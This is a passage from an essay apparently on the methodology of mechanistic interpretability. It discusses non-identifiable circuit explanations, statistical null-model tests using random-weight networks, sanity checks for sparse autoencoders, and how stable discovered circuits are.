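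The study tested five Qwen-3 models, ranging from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". A model must output "an" rather than "a" before it can output "accountant". All the models usually succeeded when the answer was "a", the more common article. Only the largest produced "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it, while the two smallest always predicted "a".

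The researchers used transcoders to find which features for the planned word were active before the article. A feature counted if it promoted that word or if the word occurred in at least five of the ten texts that most activated the feature. This rule is a good example of a stated key because a program can apply it without knowing how an intervention will turn out.

Setting these features to zero made models less likely to output "an" where they had been right. Multiplying them by five made models much more likely to output "an" where they had been wrong. Neither change had much effect when the correct article was "a". Zeroing random features also sometimes reduced performance, but multiplying random features did not improve it.

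Hanna and Ameisen also tested a simpler explanation, that the "accountant" feature directly promotes both "accountant" and "an". They changed the planning features while holding all the other features fixed. The effects were much weaker than before, and multiplying the features hurt as often as it helped. This suggests that the planning features work partly through other features that promote "a" or "an", as the graphs had indicated.

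Hanna and Ameisen also found planning features in sentences such as "there is 1 dog left", in which the number determines whether the verb is "is" or "are". They use this result to answer another possible objection, that the network treats "an accountant" as a single long word and produces "an" merely as its beginning. It is less plausible that the network stores a phrase like "there is 1 dog left" as one unit.

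In poetry, however, even the larger Qwen-3 models seldom met all of the same conditions for planning. They could rhyme more than half of the couplets and often represented a rhyme in advance, but they seldom shaped the line to lead up to it. Representing a rhyme in advance would have counted as planning if the researchers had required only the first condition. This negative result is weaker evidence than a failed intervention would be, because a transcoder may lack a feature for the planned word. Lindsey and colleagues face the same uncertainty with Claude Haiku, because they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

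## When several surrogates fit equally well

A confirmed prediction counts only against surrogates that predicted a different result. For example, when researchers replaced the representation of Texas with that of California inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model answered "Sacramento". This did not count against other surrogates that also predicted "Sacramento", such as one that put the intermediate step in different features.

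Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available evidence would determine its value. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) apply the term to explanations of neural networks. They ask whether exactly one surrogate for a given behaviour of a given network meets the field's usual standards. Explanations of the same thing can be compatible if they answer different questions or leave out different details, so Méloux and colleagues kept the question and the type of simplification fixed. Two surrogates then conflict if they propose different algorithms, or if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Researchers seldom state that they expect a single answer, but many papers refer to "the circuit" for a task.

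### Every circuit in a small network

Méloux and colleagues used networks small enough for a program to check every candidate circuit. Their main example network has two inputs, two middle layers of three units each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler logical operations, such as "at least one input is 1, and not both".

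The study searched for surrogates in two ways. In the circuit-first search, a program ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed and kept the 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. It then tried to label each unit in a circuit with a logical operation consistent with the unit's activations. Each circuit had 535.8 valid sets of labels on average, for a total of about 45,500.

The algorithm-first search started with two candidate algorithms and looked for units that could stand for their intermediate steps. It kept only mappings with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. There were 159 such mappings, including some for each algorithm, so even a perfect score on interventions did not identify the algorithm or its location in the network.

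Detailed results for another XOR network help explain these numbers. In one of its circuits, a unit's activation is below −0.003 when both inputs are 1, between −0.003 and 0.321 when only one is, and above 0.321 when neither is. The unit computes "not both" if activations above −0.003 count as 1, and "neither" if only those above 0.321 do. Both labels are correct, but the unit distinguishes three cases, and the labels conflict partly because the researchers allowed only two-valued ones.

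Some labels differ only for combinations of unit values that no input produces. Suppose one unit computes "not both" and another computes "neither" from the same two inputs. A later unit could validly be labeled "at least one of these units is true" or "the 'not both' unit is true". These labels agree on every input, because "not both" is true whenever "neither" is true. Only an intervention that makes "neither" true and "not both" false could distinguish them.

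Other differences are only in labelling. Of 56 formulas for XOR, four had perfect mappings in this network, twelve mappings in total. But "at least one, and not both" and "it is false that both or neither are 1" assign the same information to the same units, and differ only in which value they call 1. The other two formulas are related in the same way. Counting each pair once leaves two formulas and six mappings, so there is still more than one surrogate. In the simplest formula, for example, either of two units can stand for "at least one input is 1". The totals for other networks may include similar pairs, although the researchers tried to exclude such relabellings.

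Larger networks had many more surrogates. When the middle layers grew from two units each to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. The increase in circuits is an underestimate because the program skipped circuits that kept most of the network. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one labelled circuit. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the numbers, but adding operations beyond the fourth made no significant difference.

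Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network, with two layers of 128 units followed by three layers of three units and an output, to tell handwritten zeros from ones. The narrow final part contained 3,209 valid circuits. Each of these could be joined to any valid circuit in the earlier part, so the whole network has at least 3,209 valid circuits if it has any. This is weak evidence about large models, because the researchers designed the final part to be as small as the networks they had already studied. They acknowledge that language models may behave differently, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales should show why.

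### Queries, surrogates and errors

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* formalises an interpretability task as the three choices behind any surrogate. The first is the set of questions, expressed as a distribution μ over causal queries, such as what the network would output if a certain unit were set to 0. The second is the class of admissible surrogates, such as all circuits or all linear probes. The third is the measure D of the error between the network's answer to a query and the surrogate's.

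The expected error of a surrogate e is

L(e) = E[ D( q(N), Sₑ(q) ) ]

where q(N) is the network's true answer to the query q, Sₑ(q) is the surrogate's answer, and E is the average over queries drawn from μ. Suppose that 90% of the queries concern ordinary inputs and 10% concern ablations, and that an answer has an error of 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong. A surrogate that is always right about ordinary inputs and wrong about half of the ablations has an expected error of 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. If the proportions were reversed, its error would be 0.45.

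Several familiar scores are special cases. For example, interchange intervention accuracy is 1 − L when the queries are equally likely swaps and D is either 0 or 1.

A task can go wrong in two independent ways. Its residual error, the smallest L that any admissible surrogate achieves, can be large, in which case no admissible surrogate is good. It can also be non-identifiable, which means that several surrogates share the smallest L and differ in ways that matter. The XOR networks had no residual error but many equally good surrogates. A task can also have a single best surrogate and a large residual error. An example is approximating the network that computes the absolute difference between two numbers with a straight line, when the second number is held at 0 and the first ranges evenly from −1 to 1. The line that minimises the average squared error is unique, but it is flat at 0.5, so it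 is wrong by 0.5 when the first number is −1, 0 or 1.

Collecting more answers to the same kinds of query solves neither problem. It makes the estimate of L more precise, but it cannot separate surrogates whose true values of L are equal.

### Two pathways, either of which is enough

The paper's minimal example is network B from the earlier pair of small networks. Its two middle units, h₁ and h₂, each copy the input x (0 or 1), and its output is 1 if either unit is 1. There are four possible circuits, containing h₁ alone, h₂ alone, both or neither. Each circuit sets the units outside it to 0 and ignores any intervention on them.

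The table gives the answers to five queries. An entry of x means the output equals the input. The expected errors are calculated assuming that both inputs are equally likely.

| Query | Network | h₁ only | h₂ only | Both units | Neither unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | x | x | x | x | 0 |
| Set h₁ to 1 | 1 | 1 | x | 1 | 0 |
| Set h₁ to 0 | x | 0 | x | x | 0 |
| Set h₂ to 1 | 1 | x | 1 | 1 | 0 |
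| Set h₂ to 0 | x | x | 0 | x | 0 |
| Expected error without interventions | | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Expected error on all five, equally weighted | | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.7 |

If the researcher compares only ordinary outputs, three circuits match the network perfectly. The interventions eliminate the two circuits that have only one unit. For example, when h₁ is set to 1 on input 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with only h₂ predicts 0. This is also an interchange intervention, because h₁ normally equals 1 on input 1.

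A researcher cannot break the tie by using fewer queries. A circuit that answers all five queries correctly also answers any subset of them correctly, so every perfect surrogate remains perfect, and others may become perfect too.

This argument assumes that at least one admissible surrogate is perfect. If none is, dropping queries can create an artificial unique winner. Suppose the researcher admits only circuits with at most one unit. Across all five queries, the circuit with h₁ and the circuit with h₂ tie with an error of 0.2. If the researcher keeps only "no intervention" and "set h₂ to 1", the circuit with h₂ wins with an error of 0, against 0.25 for the circuit with h₁. Its error is 0 only because the researcher dropped the two queries it gets wrong, "set h₁ to 1" and "set h₂ to 0". Reporting its error on the original five queries would reveal this.

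### Thin evidence and redundant mechanisms

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two sources of non-identifiability. One is underspecification, where the evidence isn't enough to tell different surrogates apart. The other is overdetermination, where the network contains several mechanisms, each of which could produce the behaviour on its own.

Autoencoders that break activations down into features are underspecified. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out that an autoencoder can mix its features without changing how well it reconstructs the activations. Suppose one autoencoder records the amounts of speech and music in a sound clip as 3 and 1, and another records their sum and difference, 4 and 2. The second can recover the original amounts as (4 + 2)/2 = 3 and (4 − 2)/2 = 1, so it reconstructs the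 activation equally well, but neither of its features represents speech or music alone.

The main remedy for underspecification is to narrow the class of surrogates. A researcher could require that few features be active at once. For a clip with 3 units of speech and no music, this requirement favours the original autoencoder, which records 3 and 0, over the mixed one, which records 3 and 3. Sutter and colleagues considered a similar restriction, allowing only linear alignment maps. But Joshi and colleagues warn that several sparse decompositions can score about equally well, so sparsity does not guarantee a unique answer.

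More varied data can also help. Joshi and colleagues describe a type of autoencoder that learns from pairs of texts that differ in an unknown set of concepts. Under stated assumptions, it provably recovers the concepts that vary, up to their order and scale. But it cannot separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together in the data.

In the network with two pathways, the output is overdetermined. More ordinary runs would not distinguish the surrogates, because h₁ and h₂ are equal in all of them. Ablating one unit at a time is misleading, because the output changes only if both are removed. Telling the surrogates apart requires richer queries, usually more targeted interventions. We knew which interventions to try in this example, but in a large network a backup pathway may operate only in some contexts, and finding interventions that expose it is an open problem.

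Richer queries are the better of the two remedies where they are possible, because they produce new evidence about the network, whereas narrowing the class of surrogates adds an assumption. In the two-pathway network, allowing only single-unit circuits would exclude the only circuit that answers every query correctly. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* says researchers may make such restrictions but should report each one as an assumption rather than a finding.

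### Must there be a single right answer?

Realists hold that a network runs one algorithm, which researchers should try to find. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the ideal account of a network's learned internal structure its "ur-explanation" and argue that it is unique. A tie between surrogates does not refute this view. The network with two pathways has a definite structure, and three circuits tied only because the queries were too weak to reveal it. But realists need evidence that rules out the rival surrogates before they can say they have found the algorithm, so identifiability matters most to them.

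Some rival surrogates might pass every possible test. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, in which the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe a system in terms of different quantities but make the same predictions. A realist could regard two such surrogates as one theory in two notations. Otherwise, the realist would have to accept that at most one is true and that no experiment could show which.

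Pragmatists accept any surrogate that answers the queries they care about, a view close to that of Williams and colleagues. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* likewise holds that no task is correct for every purpose. But once researchers choose a task, it is an objective question which surrogates have the lowest expected error.

Pragmatists still need to consider rival surrogates whenever they rely on one beyond the cases in which they tested it. Neel Nanda and colleagues propose judging interpretability research by its success on measurable proxy tasks. Joshi and colleagues object that such success supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out other accounts of the network's internals that would also succeed on the proxy but fail at the real goal. They cite classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features, which failed when the type of data changed. A pragmatist can choose among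 rivals for convenience if they all give the same answers to every query that matters, but otherwise the choice affects whether the surrogate works.

A third view is that scientists can choose among rivals by their explanatory virtues, qualities that make an explanation more likely to be true. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) mention two research teams that studied the same algorithmic task and proposed incompatible mechanisms for the same model. To choose between such explanations, Ayonrinde and Jaburi would consider, among other things, how simple each one is, how well it predicts data that its proposers had not seen, and whether it accounts for many observations together.

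Even simplicity has several meanings. An explanation can be simple because it involves few entities, because its description is short, or because a short program could generate it. These measures may rank explanations differently. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want an explanation to be hard to vary, meaning that no small change would increase

log(accuracy) − complexity

where accuracy is the probability that the explanation assigns to the data. Take the network with two pathways again, and let complexity be the number of units in a circuit. On ordinary outputs, the two-unit circuit scores log(1) − 2 = −2, and each one-unit circuit scores −1. The formula therefore favours the circuits that fail under intervention. Once the data include all the interventions, each one-unit circuit assigns a probability of 0 to something that happened, and its score falls to minus infinity. The two-unit circuit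 then wins. Ayonrinde and Jaburi can accept this, because they count success on new data among the most important virtues, but simplicity was no substitute for the missing queries.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that simplicity cannot decide between symmetric explanations. Exchanging h₁ and h₂ leaves the network unchanged, so any criterion that ignores the units' names must rank their circuits equally. Trained networks probably contain few exact duplicates, so in practice a simplicity score would often break the tie, but the difference that decides it might be trivial. Méloux and colleagues ask whether a researcher should dismiss an entirely different explanation because it needs one more unit. They report that neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation in their experiments.

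Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend a more demanding comparison, called compact proofs. Researchers turn each explanation into a formal proof that the network achieves at least a certain accuracy. An explanation is better if it guarantees a higher accuracy or needs a shorter proof, so simplicity is judged by the length of the proof. Jason Gross and colleagues found that explanations faithful to the mechanism guaranteed higher accuracy and needed shorter proofs. Nobody yet knows how to obtain informative guarantees for much larger models.

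### Testing what the rivals have in common

Researchers can report every surrogate that fits the evidence equally well instead of choosing one. Joshi and colleagues ask authors to state the quantity they want to know, the interventions they use to measure it, and the equivalence class, meaning the set of explanations that the evidence cannot distinguish. They compare the members of this class to two iron filings, only one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. For the network with two pathways, a researcher who had compared only ordinary outputs would report that h₁ alone, h₂ alone or both together could account for the behaviour.

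The class does not always have to be small. Joshi and colleagues suggest that a researcher may need only the group of directions that contains a concept to steer a model, but needs to separate the individual features to edit one piece of knowledge.

Joshi and colleagues also examined 186 claims from 50 papers about the internals of models, and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence. For example, some researchers used activation patching to show that changing a component changes the output, then called the component "the circuit". The finding depends on how Joshi and colleagues interpreted such phrases, which may just be conventions of the field, and they describe the gaps between claims and evidence as potential ones. But they are right to distinguish the two claims, because patching can show that a component is sufficient to change a behaviour without showing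 that it is necessary or that no other component would do.

Joshi and colleagues seem too strict, however, when they say that claims about what would have happened on a particular prompt are largely unverifiable. An experimenter can usually rerun the prompt with the intervention. The result shows what would have happened on that prompt, as long as the experimenter specifies what else stays fixed, such as the attention patterns.

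A class of surrogates can support a testable hypothesis if its members share a prediction. The three circuits that match the two-pathway network's ordinary outputs all predict that setting both units to 1 on input 0 will produce an output of 1. Ordinary runs do not test this, because both units are 0 whenever the input is 0. The prediction could have failed if, for instance, an overlooked connection had allowed the input to hold the output at 0, and failure would have refuted all three circuits. The circuits make different predictions about what happens if only h₁ is set to 1, so that experiment is useful for narrowing the class.

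In all twelve perfect mappings of the XOR network, the same unit in the first middle layer carries the information about whether both inputs are 1. The mappings differ in which of the other two units in that layer stands for "at least one input is 1". A researcher can therefore make a definite claim about the shared unit, but has no basis for a similar claim about either of the others. The swaps have already confirmed the claim about the shared unit for every pair of inputs.

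This approach is harder to use in large networks, where nobody can list all the rival surrogates. Researchers can repeat their analysis with different data, settings and random starting points, and keep the claims that recur. But a claim may recur only because the method tends to produce a certain kind of surrogate, so researchers still need to test it by intervention. The shared prediction must also go beyond the evidence used to select the surrogates. For example, if 85 circuits share only the ability to compute XOR, checking that they compute it is not a new test.

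## Telling a real finding from what any network would yield

A surrogate's prediction can be new and correct and still be weak evidence that a network has a particular mechanism, because the same method might have succeeded on a network without it. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that a network has the mechanism, and runs a test that 95% of networks with the mechanism pass. If 90% of networks without it also pass, a pass raises the probability only to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90), or about 51%. If only 5% of networks without it pass, a pass raises the probability to 95%.

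In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotional photographs. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the mistake on purpose with BERT, an early language model, after replacing its weights with random numbers. The random network processed 300 sentences from film reviews. Several summary measures of its activations correlated with whether the review was favourable, at the usual threshold of p < 0.05, which about one in 20 unrelated measures will meet by chance. Correcting for the number of tests removes such results, but it does not help when a score is far above chance and a random network scores just as well.

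### Readable features in untrained networks

Researchers often score a sparse autoencoder by how easily people or language models can explain its features. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, checked whether this score depends on the network having learned anything. They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. Some copies kept the trained embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each token at the input), and others had random embeddings too. As a control, they replaced the trained models' embeddings with random noise, drawn anew each time a token appeared.

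Heap and colleagues sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A language model wrote an explanation of each feature from texts that activated it, then used the explanation to judge whether the tokens marked in a text were the ones that activated the feature. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The autoencoders also often reconstructed the activations of random networks about as well as those of trained ones.

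Other researchers had obtained different results. Trenton Bricken and colleagues found that readability scores clearly separated a trained transformer from a random one, but their transformers had only one layer. Heap and colleagues also saw a larger gap between trained and random transformers in their smallest models. Adam Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained chess model than from a random one. One reply is that most words and the concepts they express are rare in text, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare in games.

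A random network can yield readable features because it still gives each token its own pattern of activations. In one random model, a feature was active on the word "trainers" and another on "papers", both of which are easy to explain. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. A feature active on a single token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one spread evenly over eight tokens has 3 bits. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained models, but in random models it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. Some features of the trained model were active on many different tokens and still easy to explain.

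Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that a high average readability score does not establish that autoencoders have found something of interest in a trained network, and their results support this. They do not claim that autoencoders find nothing of interest there. The comparison also helped locate what training had added, which the readability score alone had obscured.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained network and made the surrogate partly random instead. They worked mainly with Gemma-2-2B, an open model. In one version of the autoencoder, they froze the direction that each feature adds to the reconstruction at its random starting value. In another, they froze the directions that determine when each feature is active. In a third, they let training change the directions added to the reconstruction, but required each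 to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value.

| Measure | Fully trained autoencoder | Partly random autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Readability of features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Match between single features and known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Precise edits to the network's behaviour | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last row is the most troubling, because it comes from interventions on the network. But the autoencoder in the third version has still learned something. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a useful direction perpendicular to that value, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The table therefore shows that high scores don't require freely learned features, but not that the learned features are arbitrary.

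Korznikov and colleagues have more direct evidence from artificial data with 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, four types of autoencoder each reconstructed about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, mainly the most common ones, while the fourth recovered 43%. A researcher could not have identified the fourth as better from the reconstruction scores alone.

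### Comparing a score with those of random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison with random networks into a statistical test that works for any method with a numerical score:

1. Run the method on the target and record the score, such as a probe's accuracy.
2. Build B null models, for example by giving the same architecture B different sets of random weights. Run the whole method again on each one and record its score.
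3. Calculate p = (1 + number of null scores at least as high as the target's) / (B + 1).

The added 1 counts the target itself. If the target were another random network, its score would be equally likely to have any rank among the B + 1 scores, so p would be 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time.

With B = 100 null models, if none scores as high as the target, p is 1/101, or about 0.0099. If seven do, p is 8/101, or about 0.079, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. With 20 null models, p can fall below 0.05 only if none scores as high as the target, which gives 1/21, or about 0.048.

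The paper states that with fully random weights as the null, no dead-salmon results can remain. This is slightly too strong, because the test still lets through up to 5% of them. A researcher who applied it separately to each of BERT's 12 layers would also repeat the mistake made with the salmon. The simplest correction for multiple tests, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 12 layers, the threshold becomes 0.05/12, or about 0.0042, and a p-value that low requires at least 239 null models.

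The paper applies the test in three experiments with probes. In the first, which used 1,000 sentences, the probes used BERT's average activations to predict whether a film review was favourable. Every layer of the trained network did much better than guessing, but no layer's result was statistically distinguishable from the results of 100 copies of BERT with random weights, although the later layers' advantage over the random copies showed a clear upward trend.

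In the second experiment, the probes predicted each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, in 500 sentences. Only probes on the middle layers scored significantly higher than probes on the random networks, and their advantage was much smaller than their advantage over always guessing the most common part of speech.

The comparison isolates what the trained network adds, so the other layers may still contain information about parts of speech. Much of that information is available from the words themselves. A probe can learn that "the" is an article from any network that represents "the" consistently, and the paper notes that such information survives a pass through random layers. Similarly, BERT's layers may help detect sentiment even though the first experiment failed to find a difference. A larger test might confirm the upward trend.

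A third experiment kept the trained embeddings of a small Pythia model and randomised only the layers above them. Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the model's activations on the places' names. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location, and this fell to about 38% after the random layers. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and the difference was statistically clear by the last few layers. The claim that the network represents where places are would have been true of the embeddings alone, so the finding about the later layers is their improvement over random layers.

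### Choosing the null model

The third experiment addressed a different question from the first two, so it needed a different null model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several kinds of null and recommends that researchers report which they used.

| Null | What it keeps | What a higher score for the target suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights throughout | The architecture and the input text | Training made a difference |
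| Random weights in some layers only | Everything learned elsewhere | Those layers made a difference |
| Shuffled labels | The trained network and its activations | The method did more than fit arbitrary labels |
| Rotated activations | Distances and angles between activations | The particular units or directions matter |
| An early checkpoint | The architecture and part of the training | Later training made a difference |

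The wrong control can make a test impossible to pass or almost impossible to fail. Rotating a layer's recorded activations mixes its units together, which is a good control for the claim that one particular unit tracks sentiment. It's useless for testing the accuracy of a linear probe, because the probe can undo the rotation and score the same as before. A probe trained on shuffled sentiment labels is too easy to beat, because almost any probe that picks up on words such as "awful" will do better, even if the network has random weights.

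Random weights are also a weak baseline for claims about a specific mechanism, since a trained network differs from a random one in many ways. Suppose a researcher claims that the bank's network computes a risk score from missed payments. Beating random networks would suggest that training had produced something relevant to loans, but not that it had produced this score. A better baseline would be an otherwise identical network trained on the same records without the missed-payments column, because it would share most of what the target had learned about lending.

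### Testing circuits against random circuits

For a claim about a circuit, researchers can keep the trained network and compare the proposed circuit with others chosen at random. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, combined such comparisons with three stricter tests, which correspond to properties of an ideal circuit:

- Equivalence: on a random input, the circuit is about as likely to outperform the full network as to do worse.
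- Independence: once the circuit is removed, the performance of what remains is statistically unrelated to the performance of the full network.
- Minimality: every connection matters more to the circuit than a connection added at random would.

They tested six circuits. Two came from transformers that the compiler Tracr had built from code, so the correct circuits were known. One reverses a sequence, and the other computes the proportion of its items that are x. Researchers had found the other four in trained transformers. The induction circuit continues a repeated pattern, and the docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function. The remaining two are in GPT-2 Small. One identifies indirect objects, and the other completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

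| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled circuits | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Induction | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Docstring | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Indirect objects | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Later year | Failed | Failed | Failed |

The compiled circuits complement a null model by showing that a correct circuit can pass. But a circuit passes these tests when the data don't reveal a violation, so passing is easier in a small or noisy experiment. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss real violations.

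The equivalence test also does not measure how much a circuit's scores differ from the network's, so a circuit can fail it and still closely approximate the network. For example, a circuit that scored 0.001 lower than the network on every input would fail. A circuit that scored far too high on half the inputs and far too low on the other half would pass.

The comparisons with random circuits were more favourable. The two GPT-2 circuits matched the network's behaviour significantly better than random circuits that contained 90% of the network's connections. The induction and docstring circuits beat random circuits with 30% of the connections. All four circuits are clearly better than arbitrary selections, but they may still contain unnecessary parts. Shi and colleagues could remove about half the connections from the later-year circuit, and about 20% from the indirect-object circuit, without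 making either a worse match for the network.

Shi and colleagues also compared the damage from removing each circuit with the damage from removing random connections. Removing any of the four circuits did more damage than removing the same number of random connections from outside it. When the random connections could come from anywhere in the network, this held for every circuit except the docstring one. However, when the researchers replaced the missing activations with values from altered prompts, removing either of the two GPT-2 circuits did more damage than removing every connection in the network. This did not happen when they set the activations to zero. They conclude that damage alone is a poor measure of a circuit's quality.

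### Circuits that change with the data

A circuit may outperform random circuits and still depend on which prompts the researcher happened to use. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) studied a popular family of methods that estimate the importance of each connection, average the estimates over many prompts, and keep the most important connections. They tested these methods on GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, using three simple language tasks.

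The researchers measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of connections they share by the number that appear in either. For example, two circuits of 20 connections that share 12 have an overlap of 12/28, or 0.43. To imitate collecting a different sample, they drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts, with some prompts repeated and others left out, and used each to search for a circuit. The average overlap was 0.56. If two circuits of equal size overlap by that much, about 72% of the connections in one also appear in the other.

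Changing the method's settings could have a much larger effect. In one Llama model, two settings produced circuits of 10 and 28 connections for the later-year task. The circuits matched the network about equally well, each giving a different answer from it on about 20% of prompts, but they shared only three of their 35 distinct connections, an overlap of 0.086.

The overlap was even lower on the indirect-object task, at 0.071, but this result is less informative. Both circuits disagreed with the network on 69% of prompts on that task, so neither was a good surrogate.

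Part of the variation is in the network itself. When Méloux and colleagues measured the effects of connections in GPT-2 exactly, the effect of a typical connection still varied from prompt to prompt by about half its average size. The fast estimates that researchers normally use varied by more than the average. Unstable circuits may also reflect rival circuits that fit equally well, but instability doesn't prove this, since noise could produce it too. The measure of overlap counts all connections equally, so a circuit might also look unstable because a few unimportant connections come and go around a stable core.

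Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest an average overlap of 0.8 across at least 100 resampled datasets as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports a new method that substantially reduces the variation between samples, which suggests that some of that variation came from the older methods. The paper also finds that prompts with different wording tend to activate different circuits. Méloux and colleagues found a fairly high overlap of 0.80 after paraphrasing, though the two papers may have changed the wording to different degrees. If different wordings do activate different circuits, more data will not produce a single circuit for the task, and a claim about a circuit has to specify the wording it covers.

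### A margin of error that allows repeated looks

Even after researchers choose a surrogate, its score depends on which inputs and interventions they sampled. Asiaee's method, Certified Interventional Fidelity, puts a margin of error on such scores. It certifies a statement about an average, such as "the surrogate agrees with the network on at least 90% of swaps", for stated distributions of inputs and interventions.

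For scores between 0 and 1 and a number of tests n fixed in advance, a standard margin of error is

√( log(2/δ) / 2n )

where δ is the accepted probability of error. With 1,000 tests and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 0.043. In practice, researchers often look at the results after 100 tests, then after 200, and stop when the score looks good enough. Each look is another chance for a lucky run to clear the target, so the total probability of error can rise well above 5%.

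One remedy is to divide the 5% chance of error, δ, among all the possible looks. The nth look gets a share of 6δ/(π²n²), and these shares add up to δ because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6. The chance that any interval misses the true average is then at most 5%, however often the researcher looks and whenever they stop. This widens the margin after 1,000 tests from 0.043 to about 0.095.

Asiaee reduces the number of tests needed with a method based on betting. For each possible value of the true average, the program simulates a gambler who bets against that value on fair terms. If the value is correct, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 20, so the program rules out any value for which the gambler reaches that multiple. In the experiments, this typically required 10 to 30 times fewer tests than the wider margin. Researchers may also concentrate on interventions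 that they suspect will fail, if they weight the results to compensate. For example, if they sample a kind of swap twice as often as the stated distribution requires, each result counts half.

The certificate holds only for the stated interventions. Asiaee trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and built surrogates that reduced one layer from 512 units to 256, either by removing units or by merging them. The interventions swapped in values from another image, and each of the 256 units had either a 10% or a 50% chance of being swapped.

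| How the surrogate was made | Agreement at 10% | Agreement at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the units that vary most | 99.0% | 68.9% |
| Merge units with fitted formulas | 98.4% | 55.9% |
| Keep units at random | 95.4% | 52.1% |

All three surrogates agree with the network on at least 90% of swaps under the milder interventions, and Asiaee could certify this, but none reaches 90% under the harsher ones.

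The last row also shows why a baseline is needed. Keeping units at random earned a certificate of 90% after 249 tests. Reporting only that certificate for the units that vary most would therefore give no evidence that choosing them was better than choosing at random. Asiaee acknowledges that the method makes an estimate reliable but cannot determine whether the score measures the mechanism of interest.

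### One claim, stated badly and well

Suppose a researcher studying the bank's loan network reports that it has a feature for missed payments and that changing this feature changes the network's decisions. Almost any result would fit this claim, because the researcher hasn't specified which activations make up the feature, how large the effect should be, or in which direction. The researcher may also have tested the feature on the same applicants they used to find it, and changing a random direction in the same layer might affect decisions just as much.

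A better version would read:

"In the bank's current network, direction v in the fourth layer represents whether an applicant has missed payments. We found v by swapping activations between applicants who are employees. For self-employed applicants who have missed payments, we predict that replacing the activation along v with its value from a similar applicant who has not missed any will raise the probability of approval by 0.20 on average. We will test this on 4,000 pairs, and the claim fails if the average is below 0.15 or above 0.25. We will also repeat our search 100 times with the records of missed payments shuffled, and we predict that no more than four of the resulting directions will raise the probability as much as v does."

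The test uses a category of applicant that was not used to find v. The figure of 0.20 should come from the surrogate, so that an error in its size is evidence against the surrogate. A change in probability can range from −1 to 1, twice the range of the earlier scores, so the standard margin of error doubles. For 4,000 independent pairs, fixed in advance, the margin is about 0.043.

If the average rise is 0.20, the interval is 0.157 to 0.243, entirely within the predicted range. If the average is 0.08, the interval is 0.037 to 0.123 and the claim is refuted, although this result would have counted as a success under the first version. If the average is 0.16, the interval is 0.117 to 0.203, and the result is inconclusive without a larger test.

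Even if the probability rose by exactly 0.20, 40 of the 100 directions from the shuffled searches might raise it by at least as much. Then p would be 41/101, or about 0.41. The researcher would have predicted the size of the effect correctly, but would have no evidence that it had anything to do with missed payments.
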